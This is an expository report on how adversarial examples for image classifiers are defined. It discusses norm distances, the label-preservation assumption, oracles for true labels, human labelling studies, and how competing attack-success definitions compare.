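# Defining adversarial examples by the true label, and the symmetry of sensitivity and invariance errors

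## Classifiers, labels and the small-perturbation definition

An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, and most of that research looks for changes that are too slight to matter to a person but flip the classifier's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced the reverse failure in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, but some classifiers trained to resist small changes still labelled it 3.

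Those classifiers are wrong about the altered digit. But by the definition most researchers use, it isn't an adversarial example, because their output didn't change. A standard robustness test would count the answer 3 as correct.

### Classifiers and their data

A classifier is a function, written f, that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The labels are called classes, and for handwritten digits there are ten, 0 to 9. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is represented as 784 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white, so every possible image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A neural network computes a score for each class at that point, and f returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score and the prediction switches from one to the other. The boundary runs through the whole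 space, including large regions that contain no handwritten digits, and f still returns a digit for images in those regions, such as television static.

Engineers fit f to training data, a set of labelled images. They adjust the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce a loss, which grows as the score for the correct class falls. They then evaluate f on test data, labelled images held back from training. The share of test images that f labels correctly is its standard or "clean" accuracy.

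Two image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, come up often. MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that nearly every MNIST pixel is close to pure black or pure white. This is unusual, and it matters later in the report. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

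### Distances between images

To say that a picture has "barely changed", one needs a number. Take a picture of only three pixels, with values (0.0, 0.5, 1.0), and alter it to (0.3, 0.5, 0.6). The changes are 0.3, 0 and −0.4. Three ways of measuring their size dominate the literature:

- The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0 + 0.16) = 0.5.
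- The L-infinity distance, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.4.

A fourth, L1, adds up the sizes of the changes, giving 0.7. (Mathematicians would object that a count of pixels isn't a norm in the strict sense. The field calls it one anyway.) These distances can disagree about which of several changes is the small one, as three alterations of the same picture show:

| Altered picture, starting from (0.0, 0.5, 1.0) | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
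|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.6) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| (1.0, 0.5, 1.0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.8) | 3 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

Turning one black pixel white is the smallest of these changes by L0 and the largest by both other measures.

The norm ball of radius ε (epsilon) around an image x contains every input within distance ε of x. For example, an L∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains every image made by changing each pixel of x by at most 0.1. The altered 3 is at an L0 distance of 20 from the original. Tramèr and colleagues' method kept only pixel changes larger than half the full range, so the L∞ distance must exceed 0.5, and the L2 distance is between 2.2 and 4.5. The altered 3 is therefore close to the original in L0 but fairly far from it in L∞. Tramèr and colleagues also built digits that stay within common L∞ limits.

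### The standard definition and robust error

Start from a test image x with correct label y, which f classifies correctly. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

f(x′) ≠ f(x)  and  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In words, the prediction changes, and the distance between the two images is at most ε. Some papers don't require f to classify x correctly, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

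The small-perturbation definition took shape over about a year. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They set no maximum distance, and searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a network output a wrong label of their choosing. After these changes, the network labeled a set of ordinary photographs "ostrich", though the photographs looked the same as before. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) instead set a maximum distance and asked how much damage an attacker could do within it. They used distance to represent the attacker's effort or constraints, such as how many words a spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing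 Adversarial Examples*, used L∞ distance and introduced an attack that takes very little computation, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The small-perturbation definition is still common, and appears for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Researchers turn the definition into a score for a whole classifier, its robust error:

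robust error of f at radius ε  =  E [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ y } ]

In this formula, a test image x with label y scores 1 if any change Δ of size at most ε makes the prediction differ from y, and 0 otherwise. The E denotes the average of these scores over images, which is the robust error. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error, the share of images for which f returns y under every allowed change. Because Δ can be zero, an image that f already gets wrong also counts as an error, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

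Robust accuracy depends on every change in the ball, but *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing this maximum exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead run attacks, which are programs that search the ball for a change that causes an error. An attack can miss such a change, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. The RobustBench leaderboard runs four attacks in sequence. Its main limit for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ radius of 8/255, meaning that each colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. In April 2026, the table for that limit listed an ordinary classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

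Most of that gain comes from adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as two opposing optimisations. An inner search moves each training image within its norm ball to make the loss as high as possible, and an outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. The altered image keeps the original's label. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), adversarial training remains the most widely studied defence, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarially trained models averaged 7.6 points less clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design.

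Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no point in the ball around a given image changes the prediction. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses the advantage that this guarantee also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Tramèr and colleagues examined one certified MNIST model with a proof that, for at least 87% of test images, it returns the original label everywhere within a very large L∞ radius of 0.4. But the proof only shows that f gives the same answer across the ball, and doesn't establish whether that answer is correct at every point.

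### The label-preservation assumption

Write O for the oracle, the person or procedure whose label for an input counts as correct. The robust error formula compares f(x + Δ) with y, and y is the label of the untouched image. Nobody consults O about the altered one. The comparison is only fair if the altered image still deserves the old label, that is, if

O(x′) = O(x)  whenever  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This is the label-preservation assumption, which Tramèr and colleagues state outright as the premise of the standard definition. Szegedy and colleagues had relied on it from the start, writing that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", though a few pages later they claim only that imperceptible changes do not "normally" do so. Jacobsen and colleagues instead made O(x′) = O(x) an explicit condition of the definition. This is more careful, but applying the definition then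 requires determining O(x′).

For the original image, the oracle and the classifier both return 3. For the altered image, the oracle returns 5 and the classifier still returns 3. Tramèr and colleagues allowed 25 changed pixels when they scored MNIST models under L0, so a 20-pixel alteration is inside the ball, and the assumption fails for that ball. Their score measures how often a model keeps the original label, which was 0% of images for their undefended model and 65% for the best defended one. Every altered 3 that a model still classifies as 3 raises its score, whatever a person would now call the digit.

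Researchers accept this assumption mostly because it lets them score an attack without asking anyone for a new label. A program can check whether the attack worked by comparing f(x′) with the label already on file. Tramèr and colleagues trained their MNIST models for ten passes over 60,000 training images, which comes to 600,000 altered digits per model, none of which a person had to look at. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training replaces the human labeler with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

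Besides being convenient, fixing the distance and the label makes a claim of robustness testable, and Carlini and colleagues argue that such a claim is worth little unless an experiment could refute it. They concede that the small-distance setting is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats well. But they argue that a model that fails even in this setting will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, so the test is worth passing, even if passing it proves less than one would like. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls it widely recognised that pixel distances don't track human vision closely, but they have no obvious replacement. One could train a second network to judge whether two images mean the same thing, but *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* points out that an attacker might fool both the judge and the classifier.

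The assumption is safer when the radius is smaller, and the early papers used very different radii. Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a case that is hard to dispute. Digital images commonly store 256 levels per pixel, so the file cannot record a change smaller than one level, and a classifier should not react to it. For MNIST, however, they use an L∞ radius of 0.25 in the same paper, about sixty times larger. They justify this in a footnote on the grounds that MNIST pixels encode little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This is reasonable for the images their attack produced, but the assumption covers every image in the ball, including ones that an attack on a classifier is not designed to find.

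Biggio and colleagues came close to finding such an image. Their attack had to make a classifier mistake a 3 for a 7 while changing the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total. That is equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from black to white, about the same amount of ink as in the 3 that became a 5. A plain attack fooled the classifier with an image that only weakly resembled a 7. When they added a term that favoured images resembling genuine 7s, they described the result as looking like a mixture of the two digits, and it isn't obvious what a person would call it.

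The radii on today's leaderboards are far smaller than that, and researchers chose them so that the true label "should stay the same", as Croce and colleagues put it. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the top CIFAR-10 entry, classed 727 of its model's 2,629 errors on attacked images as invalid, because the attack had obscured the labelled object or added signs of a different one.

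## Who or what supplies the true label

Someone has to decide what an attacked image now shows before calling it invalid. Researchers can skip that decision if they assume that the attack preserves the label. Without this assumption, they need an oracle to supply the true label, and they have to say who or what that oracle is.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) criticized earlier definitions for overlooking the oracle, a decision process that generates the true labels for a task, and included one in their own definition. Their oracle is task-specific, so the same photograph can be "dog" in one task and "outdoors" in another. It has finite knowledge and is noise-free, so it always gives the same input the same label within a task. They leave noisy oracles to future work, although human labellers are almost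 inevitably noisy.

Wang and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x) that is also close to x by the oracle's own standard of similarity. In their model, the oracle first extracts the features that matter and then makes a simple decision from them. A person sorting handwritten zeros ignores the background, so by that person's standard a speck in the corner changes nothing, whatever its pixel distance. This is a better notion of "small" than an L2 radius, but nobody can write it down for a human labeller, and Wang and colleagues note that most earlier studies used pixel distance instead.

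Their oracle must return one of the task's classes for every input. Tramèr and colleagues also let the oracle return ⊥, which marks an input as "un-labelable". Their broadest definition of an adversarial example is any input that someone creates so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Taken literally, this includes every picture of television static given to a digit classifier, because f returns a digit and O returns ⊥. They therefore require f to match the oracle only on inputs that have a class. Their definition of an invariance adversarial example, an input whose true label has changed while the prediction has not, explicitly excludes ⊥.

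### Rules, tests, people and probabilities

The simplest oracle is a formula. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), a theoretical study of how models fit their data, defines the true label as the input's component along one fixed direction, so any change at right angles to that direction preserves the label exactly. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, work with strings of bits and a logical rule, for example "1 if bits 1, 5 and 8 are all 1, otherwise 0". The rule gives every string a label, takes almost no computation, and involves no human judges who could disagree.

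When a formula defines the true label, human opinion does not determine it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where a model should match the arithmetic and not what people guess in a hurry. They insist that an adversarial example causes a mistake, and that a mistake is not the same as a departure from human judgement. However, nobody has a formula for labels such as "cat".

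For some tasks, a test can supply the true label instead. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on two programs that detect malicious PDF files. The attackers altered a malicious PDF, then checked whether it was still malicious by opening it in a sandbox, a virtual machine with a PDF reader installed. They recorded what the file did, including its network activity, and compared this with the behaviour of the original. The attack evaded both detectors every time, partly because the detectors relied on superficial features such as the presence of a long comment section. Wang and colleagues explain that a classifier is still useful as a substitute for the sandbox because the sandbox is slow and requires much more computation. The sandbox would also mislabel a file that acts maliciously only outside the virtual machine.

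For photographs, the oracle is nearly always people. Using one person costs less, but that person may be careless or eccentric. A panel is safer, but it needs a rule for turning votes into a label. When Tramèr and colleagues had people relabel their altered digits, they counted a new label only if more than 70% of the panel agreed on it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) required unanimity in a proposed contest where attackers could submit any image to a model that sorts birds from bicycles. The attacker would win only if every judge called the picture unambiguously one of the two and the model confidently returned the other.

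Relying on human labels limits how many examples researchers can test. Tramèr and colleagues made one set of altered digits and reused it against every model, mainly because human labels are expensive. Brown and colleagues capped each team at ten attacks a day because people would have to look at them.

Much theoretical work uses the Bayes-optimal classifier as its oracle, because no classifier has a lower average error. It gives each image the label that the image would carry most often if one could collect every labelled image the task will ever produce. Identical images sometimes carry different labels, since one person's handwritten 4 can look just like another person's 9. If a certain image is a 4 in 70% of cases and a 9 in 30%, the classifier returns 4 and is wrong about that image 30% of the time.

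Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, use the Bayes-optimal classifier as the oracle in their theorems. They specify it only on the support of the data, roughly the set of inputs that can occur. Outside the support there are no label frequencies to compare, so two classifiers can give the same input different labels and both be Bayes-optimal. This is a problem because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, adversarial inputs might never arise in natural data. Suggala and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that people usually supply the labels and are also the standard for robustness, so a person may be treated as Bayes-optimal. That is reasonable for naturally occurring images. For doctored images the two oracles differ, because a person can still name what the image shows but the data distribution does not determine a label.

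| Oracle | What it can label | Cost | Where it has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula or logical rule | Every input in its domain | Almost none | Tasks with no known formula |
| Machine test | Inputs with observable behaviour | Computing time | Behaviour the test doesn't trigger |
| One person | Any image the person can view | One judgement per image | Images the person can't place |
| Panel with a voting rule | The same | Several judgements per image | Ties, and votes short of the threshold |
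| Bayes-optimal classifier | Inputs that occur in the data | Not computable from a finite sample | Inputs that never occur, and exact ties |

### Ambiguous pictures and divided panels

Take a handwritten 3 that someone has altered until it is partway to a 5, and a model that still returns 3. Ten people label the altered digit. Whether the model has made an error depends on the votes and on the voting rule:

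| Votes for 5 and for 3 | Most common label | More than 70% | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | Error | Error | Error |
| 8 and 2 | Error | Error | No label |
| 6 and 4 | Error | No label | No label |
| 5 and 5 | No label | No label | No label |

If the model returns 5 for the digit that split the panel six to four, the standard definition counts the digit as an adversarial example, provided the alteration was small enough, because the prediction changed. If the true label is the panel's most common answer, the model is right. Under the stricter rules, the digit has no true label to compare the prediction with. If one person serves as the oracle, whether the model is right depends on who that person is. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no fixed label for the digit unless real writers sometimes produce it.

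Human labellers on a panel often disagree. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), five online workers labelled each computer-generated attack image, and all five agreed on somewhat more than 40 to 50% of the images, depending on the dataset. For images based on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the figure was about 55%, so a unanimity rule would have discarded nearly half of them. Exact ties are a problem for every definition, and theorists mostly rule them out by assumption. Wang and colleagues assume a noise-free oracle, and Suggala and colleagues assume that 50/50 inputs have zero probability.

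A photograph of a bird perched on a bicycle raises a different problem. Its content is clear, but two labels are correct and the task allows only one. If an attacker changes the model's answer from "bird" to "bicycle", whether this is an error or a correction depends on which label the labeller chose. Brown and colleagues gave their labellers an "ambiguous / not obvious" option, which removes such pictures from the contest. One could instead let the oracle return a set of acceptable labels. Either answer would then be right, but it would no longer be clear what it means for the true label to change. For example, removing the bird from the picture would shrink the set from two labels to one, which may or may not count as a change.

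The question labellers are asked also matters. The five annotators in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) saw two images and voted on whether both showed the "same item". They were instructed to answer yes if the overall shape closely matched, even if accessories had been added or removed. Such a panel can report that O(x′) = O(x), which is all that Wang and colleagues' condition on labels requires, but when it votes no, the new label remains unknown.

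### Noise

It is easy to make inputs that people cannot label. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual attack by moving each CIFAR-10 photograph at least a set L2 distance from the original while keeping the model's prediction the same. At the larger distances the pictures look like coloured noise, but the model still gave every one its original label, with close to 100% confidence. In a pilot test, five people recognised 85% of the untouched photographs but only 8% of those at an L2 distance of 16, where they chose "cannot tell" on 83% of trials. The percentages at that distance are rough because they come from only 12 judgements, but the drop is too large to be an accident of sampling. The attack worked just as easily on an adversarially trained model with 45% robust accuracy.

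Definitions differ on whether a noise picture that the model labels "frog" is an adversarial example. It is one under Borji's definition, which requires only that the change be large and the model's label stay the same. It isn't an invariance adversarial example under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, because the oracle returns ⊥, meaning that no class applies. Brown and colleagues would also reject it, since no judge would say it unambiguously belongs to any class. A model that labels noise with high confidence is plainly faulty, but "it gave the wrong class" describes the fault poorly when no class is right. The model has no way to decline to answer, which is why Brown and colleagues let theirs abstain.

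Forcing people to choose a class doesn't do much to establish the true label. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the labels machines give to many strange pictures, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the significance of this result, reporting that the agreement was weak, varied widely between people and pictures, and fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for factors such as the choice of pictures and the available answers. If a panel must pick one of ten digits, even static will get a most common label, but that label may depend more on the available answers than on the picture.

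### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks on image classifiers also work on people. They altered photographs so that ten networks would confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, four times the main leaderboard limit for CIFAR-10. They showed each picture to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns to cut off further processing. They then asked people to choose between the two classes. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones. As a control, the researchers flipped the alteration upside down before adding it, which damages the picture about as much but no longer pushes the networks toward the wrong class. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse with the real attack than with the flipped one.

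Many people who saw one altered spider image for 63 milliseconds thought it was a snake. Thirteen participants later judged it with no time limit, and mostly saw a spider. If the oracle is a person with unlimited time, the true label is "spider", and any hurried viewer or model that answers "snake" is wrong. If the oracle is a person with 63 milliseconds, the true label is "snake", and a model that still answers "spider" is wrong because its answer should have changed. Elsayed and colleagues use the person with unlimited time as their standard, so they can conclude that they fooled people rather than turned the spider into a snake. They concede that anyone who wants to fool people who have unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labels. Diochnos and colleagues add that these pictures are confusing enough for "I do not know" to be a plausible answer, which the two-button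 task did not allow.

More time does not remove the effect entirely. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, repeated the cat-and-dog task with no time limit and 50 people. The error rate was 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on pictures with the flipped alteration, though they allow that the attack may simply have hidden useful parts of the animal. They also showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. Even when no pixel value had moved by more than 2 steps, people chose the version that an attack had pushed towards the named class 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (A neural network facing the same kind of choice followed the attack 85.3% of the time.)

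This tiny bias does not stop an unhurried person from serving as the oracle. People made few errors, even with changes of 16 steps, when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them a single attacked picture and asked for its class. An attacked picture of an omelette may look very slightly more like a cat than its twin does, but its true label is still "omelette".

### Defining the true label and estimating it

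One objection is that a definition based on human judgement seems impossible to measure, while anyone can compute f(x′) and a pixel distance. Tramèr and colleagues admit that the broad definition has "proven difficult to work with" for this reason. Elsayed and colleagues go further and find it philosophically difficult to define the real class of an image that does not depict any real object.

Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a quantity and computing it are separate tasks. In their view, researchers should define risk by whether the model is wrong about the altered input, but can use a cruder definition to approximate it when the true label is unavailable. The reply has force because measured robust accuracy, which uses the standard definition, is also only an estimate.

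If half of all people read a digit as a 3 and half as a 5, the digit has no true label for a bigger panel to find. Researchers can instead estimate the share of people who would choose each label, given certain instructions, answer options and viewing time. Once they fix those conditions and a voting rule, they can estimate O from a survey, though the margin of error can be wide. If 8 people in a sample of 10 read a digit as a 5, the 95% confidence interval for the wider population runs from about 44% to 97%, so the ten votes can't show whether the digit passes a 70% threshold.

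A panel of people also can't check every image in a norm ball. There are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 20 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels. People can only judge images that an attack or another person has already found, so a labelling study can confirm errors but can't rule them out.

### SCOOTER

The most careful protocol for collecting human judgements of attacked images comes from Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*. They study unrestricted attacks, which may recolour or redraw a picture without any limit on pixel distance. Their definition starts from an image with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. An altered version is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

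- The label that people most often give it is the same as for the original.
- The model returns a different label.
- People rate it, on average, as looking about as unmodified as genuine images from the same source.

Requiring one correct label excludes images such as a bird on a bicycle, where both "bird" and "bicycle" are valid. Fazlija and colleagues point out that without this requirement, an attacker could claim success by changing the model's output from one valid label to another. They also kept only photographs that show a single object from the list of classes.

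They recruit labellers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Since many of these attacks work by changing colours, each person must read five colour-vision plates without a mistake. They must then spot the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Participants who pass both tests rate 106 images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are genuine, fifty come from the attack under study, and six are attention checks, such as a picture with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two of these checks is disqualified. Across six studies, the team sent 599 invitations, all to people who had reported normal colour vision, but still recorded 104 failures on the colour plates, some probably from inattention. They ended up with 346 usable participants, between 50 and 74 per attack. Simulations on the first three studies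 suggested that 50 participants are enough for a stable average.

The six attacks all targeted the same adversarially trained network, and none passed the test of looking genuine. The test is well designed because Fazlija and colleagues required positive evidence that the average ratings lay within 0.2 points of each other, whereas a study can fail to find a difference just by being too small. The closest attack averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for the genuine images in the same study, and it fooled the network on only 8% of images. The attack that fooled the network most often, on 92% of images, averaged −1.69, against 1.03 for the genuine images.

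A study of this kind costs about £215. The team also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which cost at most $4.90 per attack. It gave negative ratings to nearly 90% or more of the altered images from four of the attacks, but to only 61% and 29% for the other two. GPT-4o was therefore least reliable as a substitute on two of the attacks that people also found hardest to judge.

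SCOOTER has a larger gap as a source of true labels. Its participants rated whether an image looked modified but weren't asked what it showed. The 34,600 ratings therefore bear on the third condition but don't test the first, since an obviously recoloured lizard is still a lizard and an image that looks unmodified may show something else. Fazlija and colleagues describe the output of ACA, one of the six attacks, as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object in abstract form. It is unknown whether people would still give those images their original labels.

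## Three labels a prediction can be compared with

To score a model on an altered image, a researcher has to compare the model's answer with some label. Diochnos and colleagues showed that papers on adversarial examples had used three different ones: the model's own answer to the original, the true label of the original, and the true label of the altered image. Each choice gives a different definition of a successful attack:

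| Definition | The attack succeeds if | What one must know to check a given x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Only the model |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ O(x) | The model and the original's true label |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ O(x′) | The model and the altered input's true label |

The error region is the set of inputs on which f and O disagree. Under the error-region definition, an attacker succeeds by moving x into this set. The corrupted-instance definition treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, and the model is supposed to recover the label of x.

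The two formulas in most common use both avoid O(x′). The usual condition for a single adversarial example, f(x′) ≠ f(x), is prediction change. Robust error compares f(x′) with the label on file, which makes it a corrupted-instance measure. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out this split. (This is a different Wang from the one who brought in the oracle.)

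Diochnos and colleagues turn each definition into two scores for a whole model. Risk is the share of inputs that an attacker can successfully alter within a distance r:

risk at r  =  Pr over x [ some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r has f(x′) ≠ the chosen label ]

Robustness is the average distance from x to the nearest successful x′, so a higher number is better. If r is zero, the attacker can't change anything, so corrupted-instance and error-region risk both equal the model's ordinary error rate, and prediction-change risk is zero.

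### Definitions that also fix the true label

Some researchers add the condition that the true label must stay the same. In symbols, Definition 2.2 of Wang and colleagues, the oracle paper, reads:

f(x′) ≠ f(x),  O(x′) = O(x),  d(g(x), g(x′)) < δ

The last part is the oracle's own standard of similarity, where g is its feature extraction and d is distance. Wang and colleagues say the condition O(x′) = O(x) can be dropped if the oracle is "continuous almost everywhere", meaning that inputs this close in the oracle's features share a label with probability 1. This is the label-preservation assumption again, but with the oracle's distance instead of pixel distance.

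Definition 1 of Suggala and colleagues keeps an ordinary norm ball and also requires the model to be right at the start:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  f(x) = O(x),  O(x′) = O(x),  f(x′) ≠ O(x)

They add the extra condition because an error already present at x is an ordinary classification error that no attacker caused, so their risk formula subtracts the error at x from the error at x′. For example, the top CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust error of 26.29%. Images that it gets wrong without any attack account for 6.32 points of that error, and attacks account for the other 19.97.

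*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* also requires the true label to stay the same and the model to misclassify x′, but it doesn't require the model to classify x correctly. If the model already misclassifies x, even a zero perturbation counts as adversarial.

The table below applies five of these definitions to a handwritten 3, assuming that x′ is close enough to x to qualify. An input that the model already gets wrong has two rows, because the alteration may or may not correct the error.

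| Case | True label, x to x′ | Prediction, x to x′ | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Wang et al. | Suggala et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label kept, prediction changed | 3 to 3 | 3 to 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label changed, prediction kept | 3 to 5 | 3 to 3 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both changed correctly | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
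| Already wrong, error remains | 3 to 3 | 5 to 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Already wrong, error corrected | 3 to 3 | 5 to 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

All five definitions agree on the familiar case, in which the digit is still a 3 but the model no longer classifies it as one. Only the error-region definition covers a 3 that has become a 5 while the model still outputs 3. The stricter definitions exclude this case on purpose, since they concern attacks that don't change the true label. They do fix the opposite fault in the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, which count it as a successful attack when a 3 becomes a 5 and the model correctly changes its output to 5.

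The alteration in the last row corrects a mistake, yet it counts as an attack under Wang and colleagues' definition. They surely didn't intend this, because they describe the usual starting point as a correctly classified sample, but their definition omits this condition.

Diochnos and colleagues summarise Suggala and colleagues' definition as requiring f(x′) to differ from both O(x) and O(x′). Suggala and colleagues treat the case of two classes, where this requirement forces the true label to stay the same. With ten digits, the true label can change and the requirement can still be met. For example, if a 3 becomes a 5 and the model answers 8, the answer differs from both true labels.

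### When the definitions agree

The three main definitions coincide when two conditions hold. First, if the model is correct at x, then f(x) = O(x), so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions compare f(x′) with the same label. Second, if nearby inputs share a true label, then O(x) = O(x′), so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions also agree. Suggala and colleagues state the second as a margin condition, which requires that the probability of drawing an input with a differently labelled neighbour within ε be zero.

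Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions hold in some natural settings, such as images that look the same to people and that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) considers the margin condition generally sound for CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs are far apart, but doubtful for MNIST, where a 3 easily becomes an 8. Both judgements depend on the radius, since a large enough ball around an image of a boat contains every image of a dog.

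When the model is wrong at x, prediction change measures only the model's consistency. Wang, Webb and Rainforth reject it as a measure of overall performance because a network can satisfy it by always making the same incorrect prediction. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, avoid this problem by requiring a correct prediction at x. If the model is wrong at x but right at a close neighbour, x might instead count as an adversarial example relative to that neighbour. Mu and Lim call this an ambiguity but keep their definition.

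Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives a formula for how prediction change and corrupted instance come apart when the model makes errors. Let A be the model's accuracy and A* the share of inputs whose prediction survives a specified perturbation. The share of perturbed inputs that still receive the original's true label is then

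A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*)

The first term covers right answers that don't change, and the second covers wrong answers that become right by changing. A model with 90% accuracy whose predictions stay the same 90% of the time would score 82%. Liu states the formula for any number of classes, assuming that the data and the model's predictions are both spread evenly over them, but that assumption isn't enough. With more than two classes, a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer. Even with two, multiplying the shares assumes that right and wrong answers are equally likely to change. If only right answers changed, the score would be 80%, and if only wrong ones did, it would be 100%. Assuming equal likelihood is fair for random noise but poor for an attacker, who chooses which answers to change.

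A failure of the margin condition is harder to deal with. A researcher can enforce correctness at x by discarding the test images that the model gets wrong, since their labels are already known, but checking whether O(x′) = O(x) requires a new label for each x′. Without these labels, a corrupted-instance score can count correct changes of answer as errors and miss errors where the model kept its answer but should have changed it.

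### A worked example with bit strings

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on random strings of bits, where each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and measured distance by the number of bits flipped. The true rule and the model each return 1 if certain bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, the true rule could require bits 1 and 2 to be 1, while the model requires bits 1 to 10 to be 1.

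This model is too strict. It is wrong about exactly the strings that start with 11 and have a 0 somewhere in bits 3 to 10. They make up 255 of every 1,024 strings, so its error rate is 24.9%.

For a string that begins 1011001010, both the rule and the model return 0. An attacker has to flip all five zeros to make the model return 1, but only has to flip bit 2 to make the model wrong. After that flip, the string begins with 11, so the true label is 1, but the model still returns 0. The averages over all strings are as follows.

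**Prediction change.** If any of the ten bits is 0, the model returns 0, and the attacker must flip every zero to change the prediction. Ten random bits contain five zeros on average. One string in 1,024 has no zeros, and the attacker needs one flip to change the prediction. The expected number of flips is 5 + 1/1,024, or about 5.001.

**Corrupted instance.** The attacker now wants an answer that differs from the original's true label.

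- If bits 1 and 2 are both 1, the true label is 1. The model nearly always returns 0 already, so no flips are needed. The exception is the one string in 1,024 with ten ones, which takes one flip.
- If bit 1 or bit 2 is 0, the true label is 0, and the attacker must flip every zero among the ten bits to get a 1. The zeros in bits 1 and 2 add one flip on average. Bits 3 to 10 hold four zeros on average, but these matter only in the three quarters of strings whose true label is 0, so they add three.

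The total is 1 + 3 + 1/1,024, or about 4.001.

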